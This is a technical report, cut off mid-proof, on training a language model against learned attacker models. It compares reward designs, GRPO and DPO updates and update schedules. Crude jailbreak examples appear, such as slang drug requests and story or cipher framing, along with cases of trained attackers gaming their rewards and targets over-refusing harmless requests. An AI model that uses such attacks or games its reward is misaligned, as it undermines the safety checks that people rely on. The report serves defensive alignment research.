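# Training a language model against learned attackers: when to update each side and when to freeze the target

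## Background: the target model, the attackers and how each is rewarded

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime, and to answer the rest. They usually collect harmful requests, pair them with good replies and train the model on the pairs. A model trained this way can still fail on a request worded unlike anything in the collection. One remedy is to train a second language model to find wordings that make the first one fail, then train the first model on those wordings. The first model is the target model, which papers also call the defender, the victim or the base model. The second is the attacker, or adversarial generator. Both can change during training. The schedule is the rule for when to update each model, for how many steps, and against which version of the other.

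In an example from *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the attacker writes a message in slang about wanting to "roll some trees tonight", meaning marijuana, and the target replies with places to buy it. A separate judge model scores the reply as unsafe. Because the attack worked, the prompt becomes training material for the attacker. In another exchange, the attacker asks where to buy cocaine. The target declines and explains the legal and medical consequences, and that reply becomes training material for the target.

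Both prompts are crude attempts at a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in a web page, email or other material that the model reads while doing a job for someone. It succeeds if the model follows the instruction.

### Origins

The idea comes from image recognition. In work that Szegedy and colleagues published in 2014, changes to an image too small for a person to notice made a classifier mislabel it. The standard defence, adversarial training, poses two nested problems, in a form best known from Madry and colleagues (2018):

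$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$, $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $L$ is the loss, which is high when the classifier is wrong. The inner problem is to find the change $\delta$ to the image, from a set $\Delta$ of permitted small changes, that raises the loss the most. The outer problem is to find weights that keep the loss low even under that change.

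Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way an image's pixels can, and early searches for adversarial text tended to produce gibberish. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write the attacks because they wanted well-formed questions that real users might ask. Their attacker wrote half a million conversation openers for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot, and a classifier judged 3.7% of the chatbot's replies offensive. They then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, using the classifier's score as the reward. They kept the chatbot fixed throughout, while later systems such as *MART* also train the target.

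### From one score to two rewards

The simplest version of the loop uses one score, with opposite signs for the attacker and the target. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a judge model gives the target's reply a score $A$ between 0 and 1 for how far the reply fulfils the harmful goal. The attacker's reward is $A$ and the target's is $1-A$.

Under this arrangement alone, the target can earn full reward by refusing everything. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore mix harmless requests into the target's training and reward helpful answers to them. *MAGIC* (2026), another system that trains both sides, uses equal parts harmful and harmless requests. Ge and colleagues score each reply to an attack for safety and helpfulness, and keep it for training only if it passes both thresholds. For example, they discard a flat refusal to write a tweet built on a stereotype,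 which scores 0.91 for safety but 0.27 for helpfulness. They keep a reply about taxes that warns against evasion and then lists legal ways to save, which scores 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness.

*CHASE* (2026) builds the distinction between good and bad refusals into the reward itself:

$$R_{\text{def}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the target complied} \\ R_{\text{floor}} + (1 - R_{\text{floor}})\,Q & \text{if it refused} \end{cases}$$

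$Q$ is the quality of the refusal. Any refusal earns at least the floor, and a reasoned one earns more. But the reinforcement-learning stage in *CHASE* contains no harmless requests, so its reward does not penalize refusing too much.

Attackers can also take shortcuts. A reward computed only from the target's reply doesn't directly measure the quality of the attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that attackers often began answering the harmful request themselves instead of writing a prompt that would elicit an answer. The researchers added a second reward for prompts that are coherent and faithful to the goal, and set it to zero when the prompt looks like an answer.

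*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that giving the attacker the negative of the target's reward makes its task too easy. The attacker can win by provoking gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer, and the target learns little about real attacks. In the paper's alternative, the attacker's reward rises when the target complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. The attacker can then increase its reward only by making one kind of request look like the other. A separate check disqualifies any attack that loses the meaning of the original request.

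These rewards all depend on the judge. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the judge model with a newer, more capable one and kept the training method the same. Eight of eleven safety measures improved, with an average relative gain of 4.0% across benchmarks. The effect is modest, but if two training schedules are compared using different judges, it could be mistaken for an effect of the schedule.

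### How a reward changes a model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and it draws each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Policy-gradient reinforcement learning samples some outputs, obtains a reward for each, and shifts the weights so that the tokens of the better outputs become more probable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the direction of the shift as

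$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $a_t$ the token it chose at step $t$ and $s_t$ the text up to that point. $A_t$ (unrelated to the judge's score $A$) is the advantage, a measure of how much better the choice turned out than expected. Nothing in the formula requires access to the inside of the judge or of the other model. An attacker can therefore train against a target that it reaches only through its replies, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did with OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

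Methods differ mainly in how they estimate what to expect. An older method, PPO, trains an additional network for the purpose, which is typically as large as the model itself, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, does without it. It samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

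$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation.

Suppose the attacker writes four attacks on one goal and only the first succeeds. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The successful attack gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, so the update makes the first attack more probable and the other three somewhat less probable. If we trained the target on the same four exchanges with reward $1-A$, the unsafe reply would get an advantage of −1.73 and each safe reply would get +0.58.

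Two features of this arithmetic matter for co-training, in which both sides are learning. First, rarer successes get larger advantages, so one success among eight attacks would get +2.65 rather than +1.73. Second, every advantage is zero when all the rewards in a group are equal, so if the target defeats every attack, neither side can learn from the judge's score. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that when both models started untrained, the target came to dominate, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. They therefore trained the attacker alone first.

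DPO works from pairs of outputs instead of scores. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a fixed copy that serves as a point of comparison. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred output over the rejected one more strongly than the reference model does. Lambert points out that this can happen while both outputs become less probable, provided the rejected one drops further.

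The original form of DPO uses pairs prepared in advance, while Paulus and colleagues produce new pairs at every step. The attacker rewrites a request in two ways, and the target answers each version twice. The judge picks the better answer to each version, which gives the target two pairs. The judge then compares the two attacks by the answers it picked, which gives the attacker one pair. Paulus and colleagues prefer pairs because language models are more reliable at saying which of two texts is better than at scoring a single text.

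### The reference model and the KL penalty

GRPO normally uses a reference model too. Reinforcement learning exploits whatever raises the reward, including flaws in the judge, and the common safeguard is to charge the model for moving away from where it started. The charge is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, multiplied by a weight $\beta$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

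The penalty is heaviest where the trained model often writes things that the reference model would almost never write. The problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

For an attacker with reward 1 for success and 0 for failure, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a successful attack by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.5$ that factor is about 7, and the attacker still writes much as the reference model does. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 22,000, and an attack that the reference model would hardly ever produce can make up most of the attacker's output. Paulus and colleagues apply the penalty to both sides and say it keeps the search within human-readable text.

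Perez and colleagues saw the trade-off when they varied the weight of the penalty, which they set on a scale from 0 to 1 that differs from that of $\beta$. At 0.4, the attacker's questions were about as varied as those from paid human adversaries and about as good at drawing offensive replies. At 0.3, the questions drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", for example asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

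### Three things called "base model"

The phrase "base model" has at least three meanings in this literature. It can mean the target, as when Bullwinkel and colleagues call the model they set out to harden the "base defender model". It can also mean the pretrained weights underneath an adapter, which is a small set of trainable weights, usually of the type called LoRA, added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Lambert uses the phrase more strictly, for a model straight out of pretraining, whereas the weights under an adapter have often had further training. Finally, it can mean the reference model, which *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes as "typically the initial base model or the SFT model", where SFT is supervised fine-tuning on example replies.

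The target model, the weights under its adapter and the reference model can all be identical at the start of training, which is probably how the confusion arose. Bullwinkel and colleagues obtain their reference model by switching the adapters off, which avoids keeping a separate copy in memory. "Freezing the base model" can therefore mean three different things. Freezing the target keeps its behaviour the same while the attacker trains against it. Freezing the weights under an adapter is a standard part of adapter training, and the target's behaviour still changes through the adapter. Freezing the reference model fixes the point from which the KL penalty measures distance as the trained model moves away. Only freezing the target is a scheduling choice of the kind this report discusses. Below, "target model" always means the model that training is supposed to make robust.

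### What counts as a better schedule

The main measure of robustness is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks, or of attack goals, for which the target fails. An ASR means little unless the test is named. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that several of these studies use as their target, had an ASR of 18.8% on the HarmBench benchmark and 85.9% on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts before any adversarial training. A fair test uses held-out attacks, which are attacks that were not used in training. Adaptive attacks are harder still to resist, because the attacker develops them against the finished model and can look for weaknesses that training left.

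A target can also easily reach a low ASR through over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Lambert recalls early chat models that would not explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program. The XSTest benchmark includes a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and the same comparison by Bullwinkel and colleagues shows why results on that set should be reported alongside ASR. With attackers of equal size, the target that Paulus and colleagues trained had an ASR of 8.5% on WildJailbreak and answered 81.2% of the harmless XSTest requests. The target from Bullwinkel and colleagues' own method had a much higher ASR, 31.7%, but answered 95.6% of those requests, as many as before training. Which target is better depends on how one weighs refused harmless requests against successful attacks. General ability is a further check, though it varied little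 in this comparison, with every model scoring between 71.8 and 73.5 on the MMLU knowledge test.

The variety of the attacks also matters, because a target trained only on questions about being invisible may have learned to handle little else.

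## The training schedules, step by step

All the schedules repeat the same exchange of attack, reply and score. They differ in which model learns from it and which versions of the two models take part. A frozen model still writes prompts or replies, but its weights don't change.

### One side frozen throughout

The simplest schedule trains only the attacker:

1. Freeze the target.
2. Have the attacker write several prompts for each goal in a batch, and have the target reply to each prompt.
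3. Score the replies and update the attacker.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attacker stops improving or the budget runs out.

The target never changes, so this schedule produces a trained attacker and a collection of successful attacks but leaves the target as vulnerable as before. Perez and colleagues used it to look for failures. It is also the only option when the attacker's developer cannot train the target, as when Bullwinkel and colleagues trained attackers for 200 steps against GPT-4.1. They first trained the attacker on single-message attacks, then trained it further to press its request over several turns.

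The opposite schedule trains only the target:

1. Freeze the attacker.
2. Have the attacker write prompts for a batch of goals, and have the target write the replies.
3. Score the replies and update the target.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

A frozen attacker is more useful than a fixed list of attacks, because a language model samples its output and so words its attacks differently each time. But its overall strategies don't change. If it usually presents requests as scenes from a novel, the target will train on thousands of these scenes and few other attacks. Once the target resists them, the attacker won't shift to another approach, because this schedule never updates it.

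### Rounds

Early systems for language models mostly joined the two halves into rounds:

1. Freeze the target and train the attacker against it.
2. Freeze the attacker, have it write a large set of attacks, and pair them with good replies.
3. Fine-tune the target on this set, which stays the same while the target changes.
4. Return to step 1 with the new target.

Paulus and colleagues describe this as the standard procedure and cite AdvPrompter, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, as an example. *MART* merges the first two steps. Ge and colleagues ran it for four rounds, each time fine-tuning both models on examples they selected from the same set of exchanges. Diao and colleagues ran SEAS (2024) for three rounds and also updated both models between batches of attacks.

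Training in rounds is convenient because each step is an ordinary training job and people can read the attacks before the target learns from them. The weakness is in step 3, where the target may learn to resist the whole set of attacks early in the job. The rest of the job then teaches it little about attacks that would still work. Paulus and colleagues call the procedure inefficient and potentially unstable, but they are arguing for a rival schedule.

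### Alternation every N steps

Alternation shortens the phases and replaces the stored set with new attacks:

1. Freeze the target. Update the attacker for $N$ steps, each on newly written prompts and new replies.
2. Freeze the attacker at its latest version. Update the target for $N$ steps, again on newly written prompts, with harmless requests mixed in.
3. Return to step 1.

Bullwinkel and colleagues set $N=10$ in their system, AdvGRPO. *MAGIC* switches every 15 steps and trains the target first. That order makes sense only if the attacker is already capable, and the researchers had already fine-tuned it on example attacks. Alternation becomes more like training in rounds as $N$ grows. With $N$ in the hundreds, the main difference left would be that under alternation the attacker writes its prompts during the target's phase instead of beforehand.

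The two systems sample replies differently in the target's phase, which affects what the target learns. In *MAGIC*, the attacker writes one prompt and the target answers it four times, so GRPO compares replies to the same attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues repeat the whole exchange eight times for each goal, so the target's replies answer different prompts, and a reply can score above the group's average simply because its prompt was weak.

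The two sides need not get equal turns. In the co-training runs that Tava (2026) reports in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, each round consists of two attacker updates followed by one target update:

1. Freeze the target. The attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and one GRPO training job updates it.
2. The updated attacker writes a new set against the same target, and a second job updates it again.
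3. Freeze the attacker. Train the target by DPO on pairs that prefer a short refusal to the harmful answer it gave, along with pairs that prefer a normal answer to a harmless request. Skip this step if there are fewer than four successful attacks to learn from.

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), a follow-up by the same researcher, repeats this schedule and adds a run where the attacker gets the same 24 updates but the target stays frozen. The two runs share a random seed and all other settings, so they are one of the few direct comparisons of a frozen target with an updated one.

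### Simultaneous updates

Both models can also learn from the same exchange. In AdvGame, the system of Paulus and colleagues, a training step runs as follows:

1. Keep both models fixed while they write and the judge forms the pairs of answers and attacks described above for DPO.
2. Update the target on the pairs of answers and the attacker on the pairs of attacks.
3. Start the next step with the new versions.

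Neither model is frozen for longer than it takes to write and judge one batch. This leaves a choice of which weights do the writing. The obvious candidates are the latest ones. The alternative is an EMA copy, a slowly moving average of recent weights, which follows the rule

$$\bar\theta_{t+1} = d\,\bar\theta_t + (1-d)\,\theta_{t+1}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights in training, $\bar\theta$ for the averaged copy and $d$ for the decay rate. A high $d$ makes the copy change slowly, so one unusual update has little effect on what the opponent sees. Paulus and colleagues use EMA copies of both models to write all the training text, and they keep the copies, instead of the latest weights, as the finished models. They suggest that models trained on text from the latest weights overfit to recent changes. The advantage depends on the learning method, however: EMA copies gave safer targets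 with DPO, while the latest weights did with GRPO.

The paper gives a "decay rate" of 0.95. By the usual convention, the copy would keep 95% of its old value at each step and lag well behind the latest weights. But the paper's formula applies the 95% to the newest weights, which would make the copy almost current. So we can't tell from the decay rate how far the sampled models lagged behind the latest weights.

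Paulus and colleagues also try to account for the target's upcoming improvement by having the judge compare attacks using the target's better answers. Training is about to make those answers more likely, so the attacker in effect trains against a somewhat improved target.

### Asynchronous updates

In the schedules so far, training waits for writing. An update can't begin until the slowest reply in the batch is complete, and meanwhile expensive machines stand idle. An asynchronous schedule removes the wait:

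1. One group of machines holds copies of both models and produces exchanges without pause.
2. Each exchange goes into a pool, labelled with the versions of the models that wrote it.
3. A second group of machines draws exchanges from the pool, leaves out any that are too old, and updates the models.
4. At intervals, the second group sends new weights to the first.

Nothing is frozen here, and the version in training is often newer than the version that wrote the text. *DORA* (2026), a system for training language models in this way, limits the gap:

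$$v(\theta) - v(w_i) \le K$$

Here $v(\theta)$ is the version number of the model in training, $v(w_i)$ is the version number of the model that generated output $i$, and $K$ is a cap that the developer chooses. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides the lag into lag from generating the text and lag from waiting. Using the pool faster reduces only the lag from waiting.

Both works deal with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which one model learns. With an attacker and a target, each exchange has two version gaps, one for each model, between the weights that generated its text and its current weights. The update can partly correct for the learner's own gap by comparing the probability of a text under the current weights with its probability under the weights that generated it. *DORA* does this separately for each output. This correction doesn't account for an outdated opponent,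 so if a reply came from an old target, the attacker still learns what worked on the old target.

### Settings in four sets of experiments

The table gives the settings the researchers report for their main co-training runs. For Tava, it covers both studies but omits the variants with a frozen target or a lower learning rate.

| | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Tava | *MAGIC* | Paulus and colleagues |
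|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 10 attacker steps, then 10 target steps | 2 attacker updates, then 1 target update | Switch every 15 steps, target first | Both sides at every step |
| Weights that write the text | Latest | Latest | Latest | EMA copies, "decay rate" 0.95 |
| Attacker at the start | Trained against a frozen target | Untrained | Fine-tuned on example attacks | No prior attack training |
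| Learning method | GRPO for both | GRPO for the attacker, DPO for the target | GRPO for both | DPO for both |
| Weight $\beta$ on staying near the reference model | 0.1 attacker, 0.05 target | 0.005 attacker, 0.1 target | 0 | 0.1 for both |
| Harmless material | Half of each target batch | At most 32 pairs, beside at most 64 attack pairs | Half of all requests | Harmless requests for both sides |
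| Length | Up to 500 steps | 12 rounds | 300 steps planned, stopped at 200 | 48 hours or 1,000 steps, whichever came first |

The systems differ in almost every row, so the schedule is only one of several possible reasons why one target might be more robust than another. The penalty coefficient $\beta$, for example, ranges from 0 in *MAGIC* to 0.1 elsewhere, though its values are not strictly comparable between GRPO and DPO because $\beta$ enters the two methods differently.

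Bullwinkel and colleagues used a frozen GPT-4.1 as the target in their attacker-only runs, but the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as the target in co-training. The attacker therefore began co-training with behavior learned on a different model.

The size of a "step" also varies widely. Bullwinkel and colleagues make two passes of gradient updates over each batch of exchanges. In Tava's experiments, one attacker "update" is a whole training job of up to 64 optimizer steps, each of which adjusts the weights once, and one target update is a job of about 12. Each round has two attacker updates and one target update, so the ratio of attacker to target optimizer steps can exceed ten to one. The attacker's learning rate is also ten times as high.

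### How long a phase should last

Suppose a developer can make 300 updates in total, each changing either the attacker or the target, and the attacker always goes first. The age of the attacker's information is the number of updates the target has received since the attacker last learned from the target's replies.

With $N=10$, the attacker makes ten updates against the original target. The target then makes ten updates against the frozen attacker. The attacker's information about the target is current at the first of these updates, nine updates old at the tenth, and ten updates old when the phase ends. It becomes current again when the attacker's next phase begins with new replies from the target. The cycle repeats 15 times.

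| Schedule | Attacker updates | Target updates | Target versions the attacker trains against | Greatest age of its information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target frozen throughout | 300 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One round: 150 attacker, then 150 target | 150 | 150 | 1 | 150 |
| Three rounds of 50 and 50 | 150 | 150 | 3 | 50 |
| Alternation, $N=10$ | 150 | 150 | 15 | 10 |
| Alternation, $N=1$ | 150 | 150 | 150 | 1 |

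In the first row, the attacker's information is always current only because the target never improves, which shows the limits of the measure. To make the target more robust, the developer has to spend part of the budget on training it, as in the second row.

The last four rows give each side the same number of updates but differ in how often the attacker trains against the updated target. Averaged over the target's updates, the attacker's information about the target is $(N-1)/2$ updates old, which is zero for $N=1$, 4.5 for $N=10$ and 24.5 for three rounds ($N=50$). Simultaneous updates with the latest weights would also give each side 150 updates, and the information would be at most one update old. An asynchronous system adds further lag, up to its cap.

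A longer phase gives the learning side time to work out a good answer to a fixed opponent, so $N=1$ isn't always best, even though it gives each side the freshest information. *MAGIC* relies on this to justify alternation. In theory, the attacker should train against a target that already gives its best possible reply to every prompt. The frozen target only approximates this, and the approximation is better if the target has had time to learn. With very short phases, each side trains against an opponent that has had little time to adapt.

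A phase can also run too long, because the target learns nothing more about attacks once it defeats every prompt from the frozen attacker. Instead of switching sides after a fixed number of steps, a developer could switch when the share of GRPO groups containing both successes and failures falls below some level. Tava has a limited version of this rule, which skips an attacker update when fewer than 64 attacks provide any training signal. The rule never took effect, but there was little signal at the start, when the attacker was untrained and only 39% of groups had mixed results. By the end, 89% did.

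Age in updates also doesn't measure how much the target's behaviour has changed. Ten updates at a low learning rate may change the target less than one of Tava's training jobs. Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing $N=1$ with $N=10$ within one system over 300 steps, with the other settings held constant.

### Restarting and replaying

At the end of a phase, the developer can continue training a model from its current weights or return it to an earlier version. All four systems in the table continue training both models. Continuing takes less compute and preserves what the attacker has learned, but it also preserves the attacker's weaknesses. For example, an attacker that has come to rely on fictional framing still relies on it when the next phase begins. Restarting the attacker from its original weights gives it another chance to find something different, but it must then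 relearn how to attack.

The target can restart too. According to Paulus and colleagues, *Lifelong Safety Alignment* alternated between attacker and target for two iterations and trained the target again from scratch in each. A restart clears accumulated side effects, such as a growing tendency to refuse. It also erases the target's resistance to earlier attacks, unless those attacks are in the new training data. Paulus and colleagues argue that their EMA copies make restarts unnecessary.

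Tava keeps the attacker's weights from one job to the next but starts each job with a new optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. An optimizer keeps running statistics from step to step, and a new one starts without them, so its first steps can be erratic. Tava therefore raises the learning rate gradually over the first four steps.

Replay means bringing back old attacks. Without it, a target that keeps learning may lose its resistance to a trick the attacker has stopped using, and the attacker could later rediscover that trick. The developer can store old prompts or old copies of the attacker. Prompts take little storage, but they never change. In the three-round example, a first-round prompt was written for the original target, and the target has had 150 updates by the end of training. An old attacker can at least write new prompts in its old style, and in a conversation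 it can react to what the current target does.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use stored copies in *CoER*, a defence against prompt injection. Each side trains against a mix of current and frozen earlier opponents, and a match against an earlier opponent updates only the current model. Bullwinkel and colleagues instead have the current attacker write the attacks in each target phase, so an old type of attack returns only if the attacker still uses it.

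### Where the harmless requests enter

The systems supply the target's harmless requests in different forms. Bullwinkel and colleagues add them unaltered to the target's batches, and the attacker never sees them. Tava also leaves them unaltered, but pairs each one with the original, untrained target's answer. The DPO training then favours that answer over a refusal, which trains the target to keep its earlier behaviour on ordinary requests.

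In *MAGIC* and in the system of Paulus and colleagues, the attacker also rewrites harmless requests to resemble attacks, so that the target can't treat elaborateness as a sign of harm. If the attacker rewrote only harmful requests, the target could earn its reward by refusing anything elaborate, including a novelist's question about a plot.

In this arrangement, the schedule also affects the harmless requests. Those that the attacker rewrites can become more misleading as it improves, whereas plain requests stay equally difficult throughout training. The rewritten requests also go out of date during a long target phase, just as attacks do.

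### When to stop

Ordinary training often stops when the reward levels off. In co-training, each side's reward depends on the other side, so the reward curve is ambiguous. A falling attack reward may mean that the target has become more robust or that the attacker has stopped improving. A level curve may mean that neither model is learning or that both are improving at the same pace.

Bullwinkel and colleagues use the version of the target from the point where the attack reward begins to level off. They think neither model improves after that, and that further training risks fitting the target to the attacker's narrow range of tactics. Zhang and colleagues select the version with the highest target reward during training, which came at step 430. The target's reward can also peak because the attacker is temporarily weak, although mixing in older opponents should reduce this risk.

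A test that stays the same throughout training is easier to interpret. Paulus and colleagues set aside 256 ready-made jailbreaks and 256 harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, and tracked the target's scores on them. Tava tests the attacker similarly. After each update, the attacker writes eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests kept out of training, and the judge scores them against the original target, so a better score can't come from a change in the target.

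Tava also set three conditions in advance for abandoning a run:

- more than 20% of the attacks are invalid in each of the last three attempts at an update;
- the share of requests on which at least one of eight attacks succeeds, having once reached 50%, is 10% or less at four checkpoints in a row;
- six attempts in a row are skipped for lack of signal.

None of the three runs met any of these conditions. The decision to end them after round 12 was made late in training, partly for budget reasons, when the results up to the 22nd attacker update were already known. Tava warns that stopping this way can make the reported statistics look more certain than they are.

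## What game theory and earlier machine-learning systems say about schedules

Game theorists have studied opponents that adapt to each other in turns since the 1950s, and several of the schedules above match procedures they analysed. In their terms, the attacker chooses a strategy $\rho$, a rule for which prompts to send and how often, and the target chooses a strategy $\pi$, a rule for how to answer each prompt. Write $V(\rho,\pi)$ for the resulting ASR. The minimax problem

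$$\min_\pi \max_\rho V(\rho,\pi)$$

asks for the target with the lowest ASR against whichever attacker is worst for it. A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against one fixed opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair $(\rho^*,\pi^*)$ in which each strategy is a best response to the other, so neither side gains by changing alone:

$$V(\rho,\pi^*) \le V(\rho^*,\pi^*) \le V(\rho^*,\pi) \quad \text{for all } \rho, \pi$$

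In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the target in any equilibrium solves the minimax problem. An equilibrium is therefore a natural goal for training, but not every schedule leads to one.

### A cycle with two attacks

Suppose that only two attacks exist, one that wraps a harmful request in a story and one that writes it in a cipher. The target can guard against only one of them at a time, and the other one works. Under alternating best responses, each side in turn switches to whatever does best against the opponent's current choice:

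| | Attacker uses | Target guards against | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Story | Story | 0% |
| Attacker updates | Cipher | Story | 100% |
| Target updates | Cipher | Cipher | 0% |
| Attacker updates | Story | Cipher | 100% |
| Target updates | Story | Story | 0% |

After four updates, both models are back where they started. The target looks perfect after each of its own training phases but fails completely after each of the attacker's.

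The game does have an equilibrium, but both sides must choose at random. If the attacker uses the story with probability $p$ and the target guards against it with probability $q$, then

$$\text{ASR} = p(1-q) + (1-p)q$$

At $q = 1/2$, the ASR is one half whatever the attacker does. No target can guarantee a lower ASR, because an attacker with $p = 1/2$ succeeds half the time against any target.

Fictitious play, a procedure from 1951, finds this mix. Each side plays a best response to the average of its opponent's past choices, not just the latest one. If the attacker has used the cipher more often, the target guards against it until the attacker's other option has the higher total. In a zero-sum game with finitely many choices, the averages approach an equilibrium, here an even split and an ASR of one half. This convergence is the classical argument for replay, and *CoER* approximates fictitious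 play with its stored opponents.

The latest choices, however, keep switching. At any moment the newest target guards against only one attack, so an attacker trained against that version would win every time. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, recount the same pattern for a broader family of learning rules, where average payoffs converge while the strategies can keep cycling. To get an attack success rate (ASR) of one half, a developer would have to answer each conversation with a randomly chosen past version of the target, or train one model to reproduce the mix. An exponential moving average (EMA) copy of the target doesn't reliably reproduce the mix, because it averages weights, and a model with the average of two sets of weights need not behave like each of them half the time.

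If the target can guard against both attacks at once, the cycle ends after one successful attack. When the attacker switches to the cipher, the target adds a guard against ciphers and keeps the one against stories, so the attacker has no other attack to switch to.

This only works if the target keeps the old guard. Against an attacker that sends only ciphers, a target that guards against both ciphers and stories gets the same reward as one that guards only against ciphers, so nothing in that phase's reward preserves the guard against stories. If training on ciphers weakens that guard, the cycle returns, even though the target had room for both. Mixing in a few story attacks makes the rewards differ, because then only a target with both guards gets full reward.

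Balcan and colleagues proved that adversarial training can cycle. Their target is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. The attacker may shift every feature by up to a fixed budget. For example, a feature might average +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, with a budget of 0.3. A classifier trained on clean data gives this feature a positive weight. The attacker then lowers the first class's average to −0.2, and the retrained classifier gives the feature a negative weight. The best attack on the new classifier raises that average to +0.4, and retraining makes the weight positive again.

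With enough features like this one and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the classifier never converges. The game has an equilibrium in which the classifier ignores every feature that the attacker can flip, but training doesn't reach it because ignoring those features is never the best response to the latest attack alone.

### Reasons for long phases and unequal speeds

The double oracle algorithm avoids chasing the latest opponent by keeping every strategy it has found:

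1. Play every attacker found so far against every target found so far, and record the results.
2. Compute the equilibrium mix over these strategies.
3. For each side, find a best response to the opponent's mix and add it to the collection.
4. Repeat until neither side can improve.

In the two-attack game, the collections soon hold both attacks and both single guards, and the mix is even. If a double guard exists, it is the best response to that mix, so the target finds it and the ASR falls to zero. The deep-learning form of this method is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), introduced by Lanctot and colleagues in 2017, which replaces each exact best response with a reinforcement-learning run. PSRO supports freezing opponents, training for long phases and keeping every version. However, each new strategy requires a full training run, and ten attackers and ten targets already make 100 pairings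 to evaluate.

One reason to train the attacker more than the target comes from leader-follower games, or Stackelberg games, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Releasing a language model fits this description because the developer publishes a fixed target and attackers can then work on it for as long as they like. The attacker in training should therefore be close to its best response before each target update, which requires many attacker updates per target update.

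Within a single exchange the order is reversed, because the target sees the prompt before it answers. *MAGIC* bases its case for long target phases on this order, so it gives the opposite advice, that the target should be close to its best response before the attacker updates.

The two orders lead to the same target in a zero-sum game if the target can choose its answer to each prompt separately. A target that already gives its best answer to every prompt loses nothing by committing first. The two orders lead to different targets when improving one answer makes another worse.

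A developer can approximate either order without freezing anything, by letting one side learn faster. With $\phi$ for the attacker's weights and $\theta$ for the target's, both models update at every step:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + a\,\nabla_\phi V, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - b\,\nabla_\theta V$$

If $a$ is much larger than $b$, the target barely moves while the attacker adapts, so the attacker stays near its best response and the target trains against nearly the worst case. Tava's settings favor the attacker in this way, with more optimizer steps and a higher learning rate. The usual proofs that two-speed updates converge assume that the best response changes smoothly as the opponent changes. That assumption fails in the two-attack game, where the attacker's best response jumps from one attack to the other when the target's guard passes the halfway point.

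Balcan and colleagues also analysed their classifier as a leader. For a linear model, a formula gives the worst shift for any set of weights. With that formula in the loss, each update accounts for how the attacker would respond to the new weights, and training does lead to the robust classifier. Nobody has such a formula for an attacker that writes prompts.

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

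Self-RedTeam, the system in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, comes with a theorem about its equilibrium. In the idealised game, an unsafe reply earns the target −1, a safe reply earns between 0 and 1, and a bare refusal earns 0. The attacker receives the negative of the target's reward. The theorem is that, at a Nash equilibrium, the target's reply to any prompt is safe. The proof is by contradiction:

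1. Suppose some prompt draws an unsafe reply. An attacker that sent only this prompt would hold the target's reward to −1.
2. At equilibrium the attacker cannot gain by changing, so the target's reward there must already be −1.
3. The target could refuse everything and earn at least 0. It would gain by changing, so the pair was not an equilibrium.

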